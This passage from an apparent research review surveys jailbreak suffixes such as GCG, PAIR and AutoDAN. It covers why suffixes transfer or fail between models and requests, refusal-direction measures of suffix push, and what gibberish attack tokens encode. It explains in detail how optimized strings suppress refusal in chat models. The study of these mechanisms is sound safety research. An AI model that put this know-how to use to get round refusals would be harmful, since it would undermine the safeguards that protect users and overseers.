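In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, and found that the same strings also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several other models. This led many researchers to conclude that GCG suffixes generally transfer. Comments on *jailbreak steering generalization*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, gave early evidence against that conclusion. The post's experiments had reused existing GCG suffixes on Vicuna-13B, where they succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with more than 95% in the 2023 paper. New suffixes optimized for that model and for each request did about as well as other effective jailbreaks.

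Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) ran a much broader test in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, first released in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimized suffixes on the three combinations of models that had done best in 2023 and tested them on 13 open models. For each model, they subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it, so a model that answers harmful requests without one doesn't count as jailbroken. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, but the average gain in success rate was close to zero on six models from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families.

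Meade and colleagues still got success rates similar to the 2023 results on four of the original models when they checked responses for refusal phrases and reported the best of three suffixes, as Zou and colleagues had. With the same method, the suffixes did not transfer to Llama-2-7B. The two studies therefore disagree mainly because they tested different models. Suffixes from two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, transferred as inconsistently as those from GCG.

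Of the 13 models, only the six resistant ones had received safety training by preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. To test whether imitation alone could give the same protection, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as the preference-trained models, but it was quickly broken by suffixes. Early in the search, the attack's success rate had risen by at least 40 percentage points on the copy and not at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Evidently, a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without becoming resistant to suffixes.

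It is less certain that preference optimization itself provides the protection. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with each method, and the two versions were about equally easy to jailbreak. They suspect the model was too small or the data insufficient. The resistant models also differ from the others in more than training method, since people had extensively tested several of them for weaknesses before release. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted transferred suffixes without any preference training for safety.

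Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. These failures are weak evidence against transfer between closely related models, because even suffixes optimized directly on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, measured how well GCG suffixes and PAIR's readable prompts transfer from Llama-2-7B to six other models. The table shows the share of replies without a refusal phrase and the average harmfulness of the replies, which GPT-3.5 rated from 1 to 5.

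| Target model | GCG, no refusal phrase | GCG, harmfulness | PAIR, no refusal phrase | PAIR, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.4% | 1.05 | 56.2% | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 1.05 | 67.3% | 2.42 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 3.23 | 79.6% | 1.89 |
| Mixtral | 96.1% | 3.24 | 81.8% | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 27.2% | 1.80 | 85.6% | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 | 72.1% | 1.77 |

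GCG's results depend almost entirely on the target model. The suffixes did worst on models related to the source model and best on Vicuna and Mixtral. PAIR's results vary less across targets, but many of its apparent successes were not very harmful. The table doesn't give rates for the same requests without an attack, so the suffix may account for little of the weaker models' rates. The choice of requests also matters. On a different set of 100 requests, GCG's rate on GPT-4 was 87.0%.

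Newer measurements also show that transfer depends on the target model. *AnchorRep* reports that 36% of GCG attacks from other models worked on Mistral-7B. On a separate set of HarmBench requests, transferred attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time on Mistral and 5.3% on average across five models. GPT-5, a closed model from 2025, resisted the prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues had optimized on small open models. However, injections optimized over several tasks transferred well to new tasks on the same model.

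A suffix can depend on details that differ between two versions of the same model. *Snare* (2026) describes a defense that adds a small set of trained weights to a model, and suffixes optimized on the original model stopped working on the adapted one. The defense is designed to have this effect, so an ordinary update might have a smaller one.

### Three measures of a suffix's effect

Transfer between requests is easier to study than transfer between models, because it happens inside one model and is much more common. Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes on 25 requests in models without preference training. The suffixes that worked usually also worked on unseen requests, even in unrelated areas such as hate speech.

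*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines what makes a suffix more or less likely to transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. On each model, they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, making 990,000 attempts per model. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human ones on 98.65% of the 2,000 replies that people also checked.

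Some requests gave way to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. There were also suffixes that failed on their own request but succeeded on others. To explain these differences, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues defined three measures, all based on the refusal direction. Let $\hat r$ be that direction scaled to length one, $a_i$ the activation at the end of request $i$ by itself, and $a_{ij}$ the activation after adding suffix $j$. The measures are

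$$c_i = \hat r^{\top} a_i, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \hat r^{\top} a_i - \hat r^{\top} a_{ij}, \qquad \delta_{ij} = \big\lVert (I - \hat r \hat r^{\top})(a_{ij} - a_i) \big\rVert$$

Refusal connectivity, $c_i$, is the strength of the refusal signal before any suffix is added. Suffix push, $\Delta_{ij}$, is how much the suffix lowers that signal. Orthogonal shift, $\delta_{ij}$, is how far the suffix moves the activation in every other direction combined.

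A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the measures differ. The first coordinate is the refusal signal and the second is everything else.

| Prompt | Activation | Refusal signal | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (5, 1) | 5 | – | – |
| Request with suffix A | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Request with suffix B | (4, 7) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Suffix B moves the activation further than suffix A (about 6.1, compared with 5), but mostly perpendicular to the direction of push. Suffix A should transfer better if transfer depends on push, and B should if any large disturbance is enough.

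### What predicts success on a new request

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used logistic regression to test all three measures together. With $P_{ij}$ as the probability that suffix $j$ works on request $i$, their model has the form

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i + \beta_2 \Delta_{ij} + \beta_3 \delta_{ij} + (\text{interactions}) + u_i + w_j$$

The terms $u_i$ and $w_j$ allow for requests and suffixes that succeed unusually often for reasons outside the three measures. The interactions let the effect of one measure depend on another, but they were fairly small. Before fitting the model, the researchers rescaled each measure to a standard deviation of 1, so each coefficient gives the effect of a typical difference in that measure. The last column shows how much of the variation in success the measures explain without $u_i$ and $w_j$.

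| Where the suffixes were tested | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

Push has the largest effect in three of the models, and refusal connectivity has the largest in Vicuna. In Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 ($e^{3.05}$), which raises the chance of success from about 3% to 39% for an otherwise average request and suffix. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same increase raises it only from about 0.14% to 0.41%. The three measures also explain much less of the variation in that model, only 19%. Adding $u_i$ and $w_j$ raises this to 66%, so particular requests and suffixes must differ in important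 ways that the measures don't capture.

When Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested the orthogonal shift alone, a larger shift was associated with more success in all four models. In their joint analysis, which compares suffixes with equal push away from refusal, this association becomes negative in Vicuna and Llama-2 but stays positive in the other two models. A suffix that strongly disturbs the activations probably moves them both sideways and away from refusal, so the sideways movement can seem to help only because the push away from refusal accompanies it.

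Connectivity and push overlap by definition, which affects how to read the result for Vicuna. The refusal signal that remains after the suffix is $c_i - \Delta_{ij}$. If success depended only on this remainder, the log-odds would be

$$\beta_0 - k\,(c_i - \Delta_{ij}) = \beta_0 - k\,c_i + k\,\Delta_{ij}$$

and the two measures would have equal and opposite coefficients before rescaling. Rescaling multiplies each coefficient by the spread of its measure, so whichever varies more gets the larger number. Of the four models, Vicuna has the widest spread of connectivity across requests. Connectivity may therefore come out ahead there because Vicuna's requests differ more, and not because suffixes work differently in it. The overlap would also explain why connectivity had no significant effect by itself in the other models. A request with a stronger signal is harder to jailbreak, but it also leaves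 more signal for a suffix to remove.

A suffix transfers only slightly more often between requests with similar meanings, such as two questions about explosives. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured similarity in two ways, using the model's own activations and a separate text-embedding model. In every model, similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in transfer. This fits the earlier evidence that a suffix's hijacking strength depends mostly on the suffix rather than the request.

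In tests of transfer between two of the models, with 9,900 attempts in each direction, suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B more often than the reverse. As before, success on Qwen fell with connectivity (coefficient −1.26) and rose with push (1.34) and orthogonal shift (0.53). In the other direction, no measure had a significant effect, but there were too few successes to detect one. Transfer to Qwen may have been more successful because a search against a harder target selects stronger suffixes, or because Qwen is easier to jailbreak with any suffix.

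### Predicting transfer and explaining it

Push is measured from the model's state just before it replies, with the suffix already in place. In these models, a low refusal signal at that point makes compliance likely regardless of what lowered it, so a strong link between push and success is roughly what we would expect from the earlier experiments on refusal. The regression also shows that push matters more than other changes to the same activation, across a very large number of suffixes. It does not explain why some suffixes produce a large push on many requests and others do not.

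Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also tested whether changing these measures would change how often suffixes transfer. They had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways. Versions with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama-3.2-1B, which explains at most about 3% of the variation. Rewarding push or orthogonal shift during the suffix search raised success in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from about 1.4% to between 2% and 3%. These results support a causal role for the measures but leave most failures unexplained.

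*One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes on a model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would also work on models fine-tuned from it. For fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that the probes had not encountered, the predictions were right about 75% of the time. The activations therefore contain information related to transfer, but the probes can predict transfer without identifying what the original and fine-tuned models have in common.

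### Shared features

One explanation for transfer between models comes from research on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that different classifiers tend to learn similar non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. If two classifiers rely on the same non-robust feature, a change that fools one should often fool the other. On this view, transfer results from what the models learned from their data and doesn't require a flaw particular to either model.

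For language models, the equivalent would be a token pattern that several models learned from their training data to treat as a sign of safety. The best evidence for this is the earlier finding that GCG runs against BERT-family safety classifiers converged on the same neurons. Chat models might behave the same way, but Ilyas and colleagues did not study text, so their result can only suggest where to look for an explanation.

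Suffixes mostly transfer only to weakly defended models, which is hard to explain if most chat models share the same fragile features. Perhaps they do share them, but well-trained models need a stronger push away from refusal before they comply. A suffix would then lower the refusal signal in both Vicuna and Llama-2-13B, but not by enough to change Llama-2-13B's reply. Measuring the push in failed transfers would test this directly, because success rates don't distinguish a suffix that had too little effect from one that had none.

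### Shared representations

In a related explanation, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model internally represents a prompt, and that models with similar representations have similar flaws. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, was later published as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

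They measured similarity in 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with half a billion to 70 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. Linking every prompt to its neighbors gives a graph $G$, and the similarity of two models is the share of links that their graphs have in common:

$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

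The comparison works even when the two models have activations of different sizes, because it uses only which prompts are neighbors in each model. Using harmless prompts also keeps the models' refusals from affecting the result.

One study tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests in each of its models and scored ten replies to each prompt. For each pair of models, a source and a target, it measured how well a prompt's average score on the source predicted success on the target. The measure was the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher average score on the source than one that failed. This probability was always high for very similar models, but ranged from low to high for dissimilar ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, prediction improved more steadily with similarity.

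These values measure how similarly jailbreaks rank on two models, not how often they transfer. Even if a target resists nearly all jailbreaks, the few that succeed could rank in the same order as they do on the source. Angell and colleagues also took activations from the depth that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look stronger than it would at a depth chosen in advance. Because they pooled all 33 strategies, the result could be quite different for optimized suffixes alone.

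*AnchorRep* tested GCG suffixes specifically and found that they transferred more between similar models only when the models came from the same family. It measured similarity by comparing how models relate harmful prompts to each other in a middle layer. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 for pairs from the same family and −0.34 for pairs from different families, where more similar models had slightly less transfer. Three other measures of similarity gave the same reversal. Similarity may matter only once models are already close, or differences in safety training may outweigh it between families. In either case, similarity can't generally explain why a suffix transfers between families.

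### Changing the similarity

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making models more similar. In three teacher-student pairs from different families, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's replies to harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. In the largest pair, with Gemma-2-27B as teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. This part of the study did include optimized suffixes, and GCG suffixes made on the retrained student also transferred better than those made on the original.

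The experiment is good evidence that training one model to imitate another increases transfer, even when the training replies contain nothing harmful. It is less clear whether similar representations cause the increase. The student also learns the teacher's wording, including how it opens a reply. GCG selects suffixes by how likely they make an opening that agrees to the request, so a suffix might transfer better because the two models now open replies in similar ways. Retraining could also have changed which jailbreaks are strong on the student, so the before-and-after comparison may involve different prompts.

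The defense in *AnchorRep* trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts relate to each other differently from those of a second, fixed model. Across five defended models, the success rate of transferred GCG attacks fell to at most 1.1%. If attacks transfer because models share representations, making those representations differ should reduce transfer.

But the training also pushes activations to point along the refusal direction, which alone could stop suffixes. Training only for separation also cut successful attacks to nearly zero, but at full strength it damaged the model's ordinary replies, so the attacks may have failed because of that damage. The defense also made attacks optimized directly on the defended model less successful in 21 of 25 tests. These attacks don't need to transfer between models, so the training must do more than remove a similarity with the source model.

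### Fitting one model too closely

Lin and colleagues propose that attacks fail to transfer when the way they hide a request's intent fits the source model too closely. To measure this, they appended a short phrase about the prompt's intent, removed one token of the prompt at a time, and recorded how much the model's prediction of the next word changed. Tokens whose removal caused larger changes had more "perceived importance".

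The researchers' example is a question about how to build a bomb. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, "bomb" and "build" together accounted for 58% of the importance. After the researchers added a GCG suffix optimized on that model, the suffix accounted for 63% and each word of the request for 7% or 8%. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, which refused the request, the same suffix accounted for 35% and each word of the request for 12% to 14%. A readable PAIR prompt's share of the importance also fell, from 67% in the source model to 43% in the target.

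Lin and colleagues also swapped the two halves of the GCG suffix. Its share in the source model dropped from 63% to 40%, and the model refused again. The suffix therefore depended on the order of its tokens as well as on which tokens it contained. They see this as a sign of overfitting. However, order also matters in ordinary sentences, and the swap was tested in the source model, so the result doesn't show that dependence on order prevents transfer.

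The percentages come from single examples, but a similar pattern appeared over a full set of requests. The total change in importance between source and target was about 40% larger for GCG than for PAIR, even though PAIR's example prompt adds far more tokens. Readable text may transfer more evenly because different models learn similar meanings for it, while a gibberish string can depend on quirks of one model's weights.

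This account resembles attention hijacking in that the suffix gains influence as the request loses it, although measuring a token's importance by removing it is different from measuring attention to it. The account fits the failure on Llama-2-13B well but the high success rates on Vicuna-13B and Mixtral less well, because a suffix that depends on the details of Llama-2-7B should fail on those models too. Vicuna-13B and Mixtral may comply so easily that even a weakened suffix is enough.

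A suffix can transfer between models because it is text, which each model converts into its own vectors. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks that directly changed a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed to transfer to others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that attacks transfer readily when models share an input space, such as text, and otherwise only when their internal geometries align. Two models can store the same concept in different coordinates, so a vector from one may be meaningless in the other. Even with a shared input space, most GCG suffixes fail to transfer.

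The studies differ a good deal in how directly they test optimized strings:

| Study | What it tested | Bearing on GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Image classifiers | By analogy only |
| Angell and colleagues, similarity | 33 jailbreak strategies, pooled | No separate result |
| Angell and colleagues, imitation | The same strategies, and GCG suffixes | Direct |
| *AnchorRep*, similarity | GCG suffixes | Direct |
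| Lin and colleagues | GCG suffixes and readable PAIR prompts | Direct, but largely from single examples |

### What a causal test between models would need

To show whether a suffix makes a difference, the test would need target models that refuse nearly all the requests without a suffix, unlike Vicuna, and are vulnerable to suffixes optimized directly on them, unlike Llama-2-13B. It would also need several independent suffixes per source model, because suffixes vary so much in strength.

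To test similarity, researchers could retrain two copies of one student model, each to imitate a different teacher, A or B. They would then optimize suffixes on each copy and try them on both teachers. Let $T_{AB}$ be the success rate on teacher B of suffixes made on the copy that imitates A, and define the other rates in the same way. The quantity of interest is

$$(T_{AA} + T_{BB}) - (T_{AB} + T_{BA})$$

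If one copy yields stronger suffixes overall, or one teacher is easier to jailbreak, that effect is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A clearly positive result would show that the match between student and teacher matters.

That would still not show whether the match is in the representations or in the wording of replies. To test this, researchers could train another copy to imitate teacher A's replies while penalizing it for having activations similar to A's. The penalty could be like the one in *AnchorRep*, but without the reward for refusal. If suffixes from this copy transferred to A just as well, similar representations would not be the cause.

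The two models have only the text in common, so a test of shared features has to start there. Researchers could replace the tokens of a transferring suffix one at a time and measure how much its push away from refusal changes in each model. If both models respond to the same feature, the same tokens should matter in both, and replacing them should restore refusal in both. Replacing tokens that matter only in the source model should leave the attack on the target model intact. If the tokens that matter in one model were unrelated to those that matter in the other, the suffix would be working for different reasons in each.

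## What the tokens of attack strings encode

Editing a suffix one token at a time can also show whether a string that looks like gibberish means anything to the model. This could be true in three senses. The weakest is that changing a single token changes the result. A stronger one is that the string carries content, which another model or another task can recover. The strongest is that the model processes the string as it processes ordinary language. Evidence for the weakest claim does not establish the other two, just as a door code fails if one digit is wrong even though the digits carry no message.

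Much of the evidence comes from strings that researchers built only to make a model reproduce harmless text, such as a sentence from a film review. They often used GCG for this too, but the search rewarded a particular output instead of agreement to a request. The findings may not apply to suffixes that stop a model from refusing.

### Which tokens matter

Suffixes that break refusal contain few tokens that can be removed without weakening the attack. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gave each suffix token an adjustable weight during the search, deleted tokens whose weight fell low, and restored them if the attack got worse. The tests used 50 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B. On average, the method removed 4.1% of the tokens from 20-token GCG suffixes (about one token) and 7.5% from 30-token ones (about two). Success rates, measured by checking responses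 for refusal phrases, hardly changed. Punctuation and function words tended to get the lowest weights.

These figures only roughly measure how much of a finished suffix is redundant. The search can adjust the remaining tokens after a deletion, so a deleted token may have mattered before that adjustment. The 30-token suffixes were also padded with exclamation marks, and some of the deleted tokens may be left over from that padding.

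*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) measures what each token does inside Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split activations into concept-like features, then selected the features that lie close to the refusal direction and strongly affect the first word of a refusal.

Features that appeared for all seven kinds of harmful request were counted as refusal features, and the rest as harm features. The harm features help activate the refusal features. Forcing the harm features to negative values lowered the refusal features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while doing the same to random features lowered it by 5% and 19%.

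Yeo and colleagues then added a suffix to each request one token at a time. If $A$ is the activity of the refusal features, the suppression after $i$ suffix tokens is

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{A(\text{request} + \text{first } i \text{ suffix tokens})}{A(\text{request})}$$

and each token gets credit for the increase, $S_i - S_{i-1}$. The complete suffixes suppressed the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. A few critical tokens had an especially large effect. In one Gemma example, suppression jumped at a word that presents the request as fiction. The most influential tokens in Gemma were mostly plausible words of this kind, while those in Llama were noisier.

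GCG failed on both models, so Yeo and colleagues took suffixes from an existing collection. These suffixes contain readable framing words, so none were gibberish. GCG probably failed because of how they ran the search, since Ben-Tov and colleagues obtained working GCG suffixes on the same two models.

The credit given to a token also depends on its place in the string. Suppose either of two words would suppress the refusal features by 70% alone, and both together would suppress them by 72%. The first word in the string gets credit for 70 points and the second for 2, though they are equally powerful. Deleting each token in turn from the complete suffix would add useful information, but in this example both words would look unimportant. Only testing the words separately and together would show that either one produces nearly the full effect.

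Another of the study's results has a similar problem. After the critical word in the Gemma example, turning down the harm features suppressed the refusal features much less further. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the word affects refusal in much the same way as turning down the harm features does. But once the refusal features are nearly inactive, any further intervention will have little left to suppress.

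### Keywords, fillers and the last token

The most detailed study of single tokens, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), concerns harmless text. The researchers studied six models from the Pythia and OLMo families, nearly all of them base models without chat training. They took sentence openings from Wikipedia, recorded how the model continued them, and used a variant of GCG to find ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuation. They analyzed 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B.

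Of the strings, 73.2% could be shortened without changing the continuation, and these lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the rest. The strings probably contain unnecessary tokens because their length is fixed and the search has to fill every position. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only chat model of the six, only 27% of the strings could be shortened.

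The last token of each string was almost impossible to delete or replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the strings never occurred in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation was about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

This finding may not carry over to jailbreak suffixes, because a chat model's template tokens separate the suffix from the reply.

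Rakotonirina and colleagues classified the remaining tokens by trying 10,000 common tokens in each position. About three-quarters of the original tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Tokens with few substitutes acted as keywords, and their substitutes tended to be related in meaning, as when a country's name replaced its capital. Other tokens acted as fillers and had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, but deleting a filler still changed the output. Fillers may matter mainly because they keep the other tokens in position.

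When replacing a token changed a single word of the continuation, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token. This modest effect suggests that the model partly combines the meanings of the tokens instead of responding to the string only as a whole.

### Whether gibberish carries content

The term "evil twin" comes from Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), *Prompts have evil twins*. An evil twin is a garbled prompt that makes a model respond as it would to a readable one. To find one, the researchers sampled 100 replies to an ordinary prompt $p^*$ and used GCG to search for another prompt $p$ that made those replies as likely as possible. They measured the remaining difference as

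$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big]$$

where $y$ is a reply. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if the two prompts produce the same distribution of replies.

One paper tested 100 harmless instructions on Vicuna-7B. For comparison, GPT-4 saw the same 100 replies and guessed the prompt behind them. In the paper's five highlighted examples, the garbled prompts had divergences of 1.6 to 4.4, while GPT-4's fluent guesses had 12.9 to 19.4. Lower divergence means a closer match, so a garbled prompt can function more like the original than a sensible paraphrase does.

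The search's success depended on its starting point, however. Its result beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Many of the garbled prompts also keep the main words of the original, so part of their content is readable.

The evil twins also worked on other models. When GPT-4 rated them on a three-point scale, 71 of the 100 prompts got the top score on Vicuna-7B itself, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. These models are all old now, but the transfer is much more consistent than that of GCG jailbreak suffixes, which often fail even between related models. This may be because surviving words from the original prompt would help any model that knows English, and because a harmless prompt has no refusal to overcome.

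Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, set a harder task. They used GCG to search for 20-token strings that would make a model write an exact target sentence with no other user input. They tried 200 targets from each of four sources, three of them harmless and the fourth a set of toxic sentences from AdvBench. The table gives the share of targets that the models reproduced.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Corporate emails | Toxic sentences |
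|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Toxic sentences were the easiest targets, even though safety training should discourage them. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the training does not extend to unusual prompts like these. But the toxic and Wikipedia sentences were also the most predictable text for these models, and predictable targets were easier in general. Prompts optimized to produce random strings of tokens, the least predictable targets, succeeded less than 3% of the time. Unlike a jailbreak, the prompts in this study also contain no readable harmful request for the model to recognize and refuse.

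On average, only about two of a string's 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and strings with more of these tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed. Some of the other tokens pointed to the source of the text. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments of the site's name, which never appeared in the targets, and strings for headlines sometimes contained words such as "news". The search apparently exploited associations that the models had learned in training. The strings therefore carry some content, but much of the text they produce comes from the model's own knowledge. Consistent with this, the success rate for facts about the Harry Potter books fell from 66% to 36% when Llama-2-7B had been trained to forget them.

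### Answering questions from garbled text

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used questions to test whether models can extract information from a string and use it, which reproducing a sentence doesn't require. They shuffled the words of a short harmless text and inserted special characters. A GCG-like search then changed the string until Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate it back into the original. They then gave the string to seven models along with a question in normal English.

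One set of 100 texts stated facts about invented companies and people, which no model could know from training. The other set contained 100 easy math problems, which can't be solved just by picking out a keyword. The baseline was the scrambled words that the search started from.

| Models | Task | Original text | Scrambled words | Optimized gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two used in the search | Invented facts | 93% | 48% | 90% |
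| Five others | Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Two used in the search | Math problems | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five others | Math problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

GPT-4o, one of the five models the search had no access to, answered 88% of the factual questions and 53% of the math problems correctly from the gibberish. The results from these five models are the best evidence that gibberish can carry content, because the models also used it for a new task. The gibberish worked better than scrambled words, which shows that the search added something beyond the original vocabulary, perhaps by restoring useful word order or supplying related words.

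The strings are partly gibberish, but they still contain words from the original text. When Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search, the results were much worse. Llama-3-8B's output also depended more on these words than on the gibberish around them.

The question also helps the model. Internal activations for the garbled and original texts became much more similar once the model had processed the question's key words. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't always understand the string without the question, and may rely on it to work out how the words fit together. A jailbreak suffix also comes with a readable request, but the request comes first, so it can influence how the model processes the suffix but not vice versa.

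Models can also learn to handle garbled strings better. After fine-tuning on garbled math problems, four models solved 31.8% of new garbled problems on average, compared with 20.6% after training on the normal versions and 11.9% when random tokens replaced the problems. The garbled strings must therefore share regularities.

A second fine-tuning result is weaker evidence. Models trained on 1,000 garbled instructions with normal answers did about as well as models trained on the readable instructions. But Llama-3-8B averaged 0.547 on a set of benchmarks after training on the garbled instructions and 0.516 after training with no instructions, so most of the benefit came from the answers. The difference was large only in Llama-3-70B (0.748 and 0.631).

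None of these three studies tested suffixes that break refusal. Their searches rewarded strings for conveying particular content, so the strings unsurprisingly conveyed it. A jailbreak suffix has much less to convey, because the request is already in the prompt in plain words. It might carry a recognizable instruction about the answer's format, as some suffixes seem to, or it might only push activations in a direction that helps the attack. Researchers could test this by having several models translate a GCG suffix into ordinary language and checking whether the translation also breaks refusal.

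### Sensitivity to small edits

If models processed these strings as they process ordinary language, the strings should tolerate the same small changes. The results are mixed, partly because the studies define success differently:

| Study | What the strings had to do | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherepanova and Zou | Produce an exact sentence, harmless or toxic | Remove or replace one token | Over 70% of working strings fail |
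| Cherepanova and Zou | The same | Remove all punctuation | 97% fail |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Produce an exact harmless continuation | Shuffle all tokens but the last | Almost no overlap with the original continuation |
| Melamed and colleagues | Match the replies to a harmless prompt | Shuffle all tokens | More harmful than for readable prompts in Mistral, less in Pythia and Phi-2 |
| Melamed and colleagues | The same | Replace one token with an "unknown" marker | Generally more harmful than for readable prompts |

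The punctuation result may have little to do with punctuation, because removing all of it usually deletes several tokens at once, and changing any two tokens already broke more than 90% of the strings. Requiring an exact sentence as output also makes any prompt look fragile. A jailbreak suffix can succeed with many different answers, so it may survive more edits than these strings do. However, Lin and colleagues' example suffix failed when they swapped its halves.

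Rakotonirina and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they made the same edits to the original Wikipedia text. Shuffling destroyed the continuation there too, but on average they could delete 61% of a natural prompt's tokens without changing what the model wrote next. About 15 of 39 tokens were necessary in the natural prompts, compared with about 8 of 10 in the gibberish. The gibberish is denser, as one would expect from a search limited to ten tokens. But in both kinds of prompt, the last token mattered most, and some tokens acted as keywords and others as fillers.

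Other evidence suggests that models process gibberish differently from readable prompts. In Llama-2-7B, the final activations for Cherepanova and Zou's strings formed a cluster separate from those for readable prompts. But the readable prompts might have clustered together only because they all told the model to repeat a sentence. Working gibberish strings also made the target sentence more likely than this instruction did, which is better evidence. For Wikipedia sentences, the typical probability per token was about 55% with gibberish and 15% with the instruction. A string that worked only as a garbled version of the instruction should not do better than the instruction. In Vicuna, however, the instruction did better.

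*FlipJev* (2026) tests more directly whether a model obeys a string as an instruction. Its suffixes reverse the answers of Jev, a model that returns decisions such as yes or no. If Jev obeyed the suffix as an instruction, a warning in the prompt about the boundary between the document and the instructions should have weakened the attack. But the suffixes reversed 155 of 264 decisions with the warning and 122 without it. This favors the alternative explanation that particular words push the answer toward "no" regardless of what they request. Jev's decisions are not refusals, but the same test would work on a chat model.

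For harmless text, the evidence indicates that strings can carry content, but the claim that models process them as ordinary language is only partly right. For suffixes that break refusal, the evidence mostly indicates that single tokens matter.

### What a readability requirement changes

Some attacks search for strings that people can read. *AutoDAN* (2023), a different method from the genetic algorithm of the same name, uses gradients to optimize for both jailbreak success and readability. It generates the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, whereas GCG repeatedly revises a string of fixed length. Generating tokens in order makes fluency easier. Changing one word in the middle of a fluent sentence usually spoils it, so a search that swaps single tokens has to pass through broken sentences to reach another fluent one.

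The resulting suffixes get past filters for improbable text and often resemble strategies that people use in handwritten jailbreaks, although the search started from nothing. A little probability theory suggests why. GCG looks for a suffix $s$ that makes an agreeing opening $y$ likely after request $x$. A readability requirement also favors suffixes that are likely as text. If both goals count equally, the search maximizes

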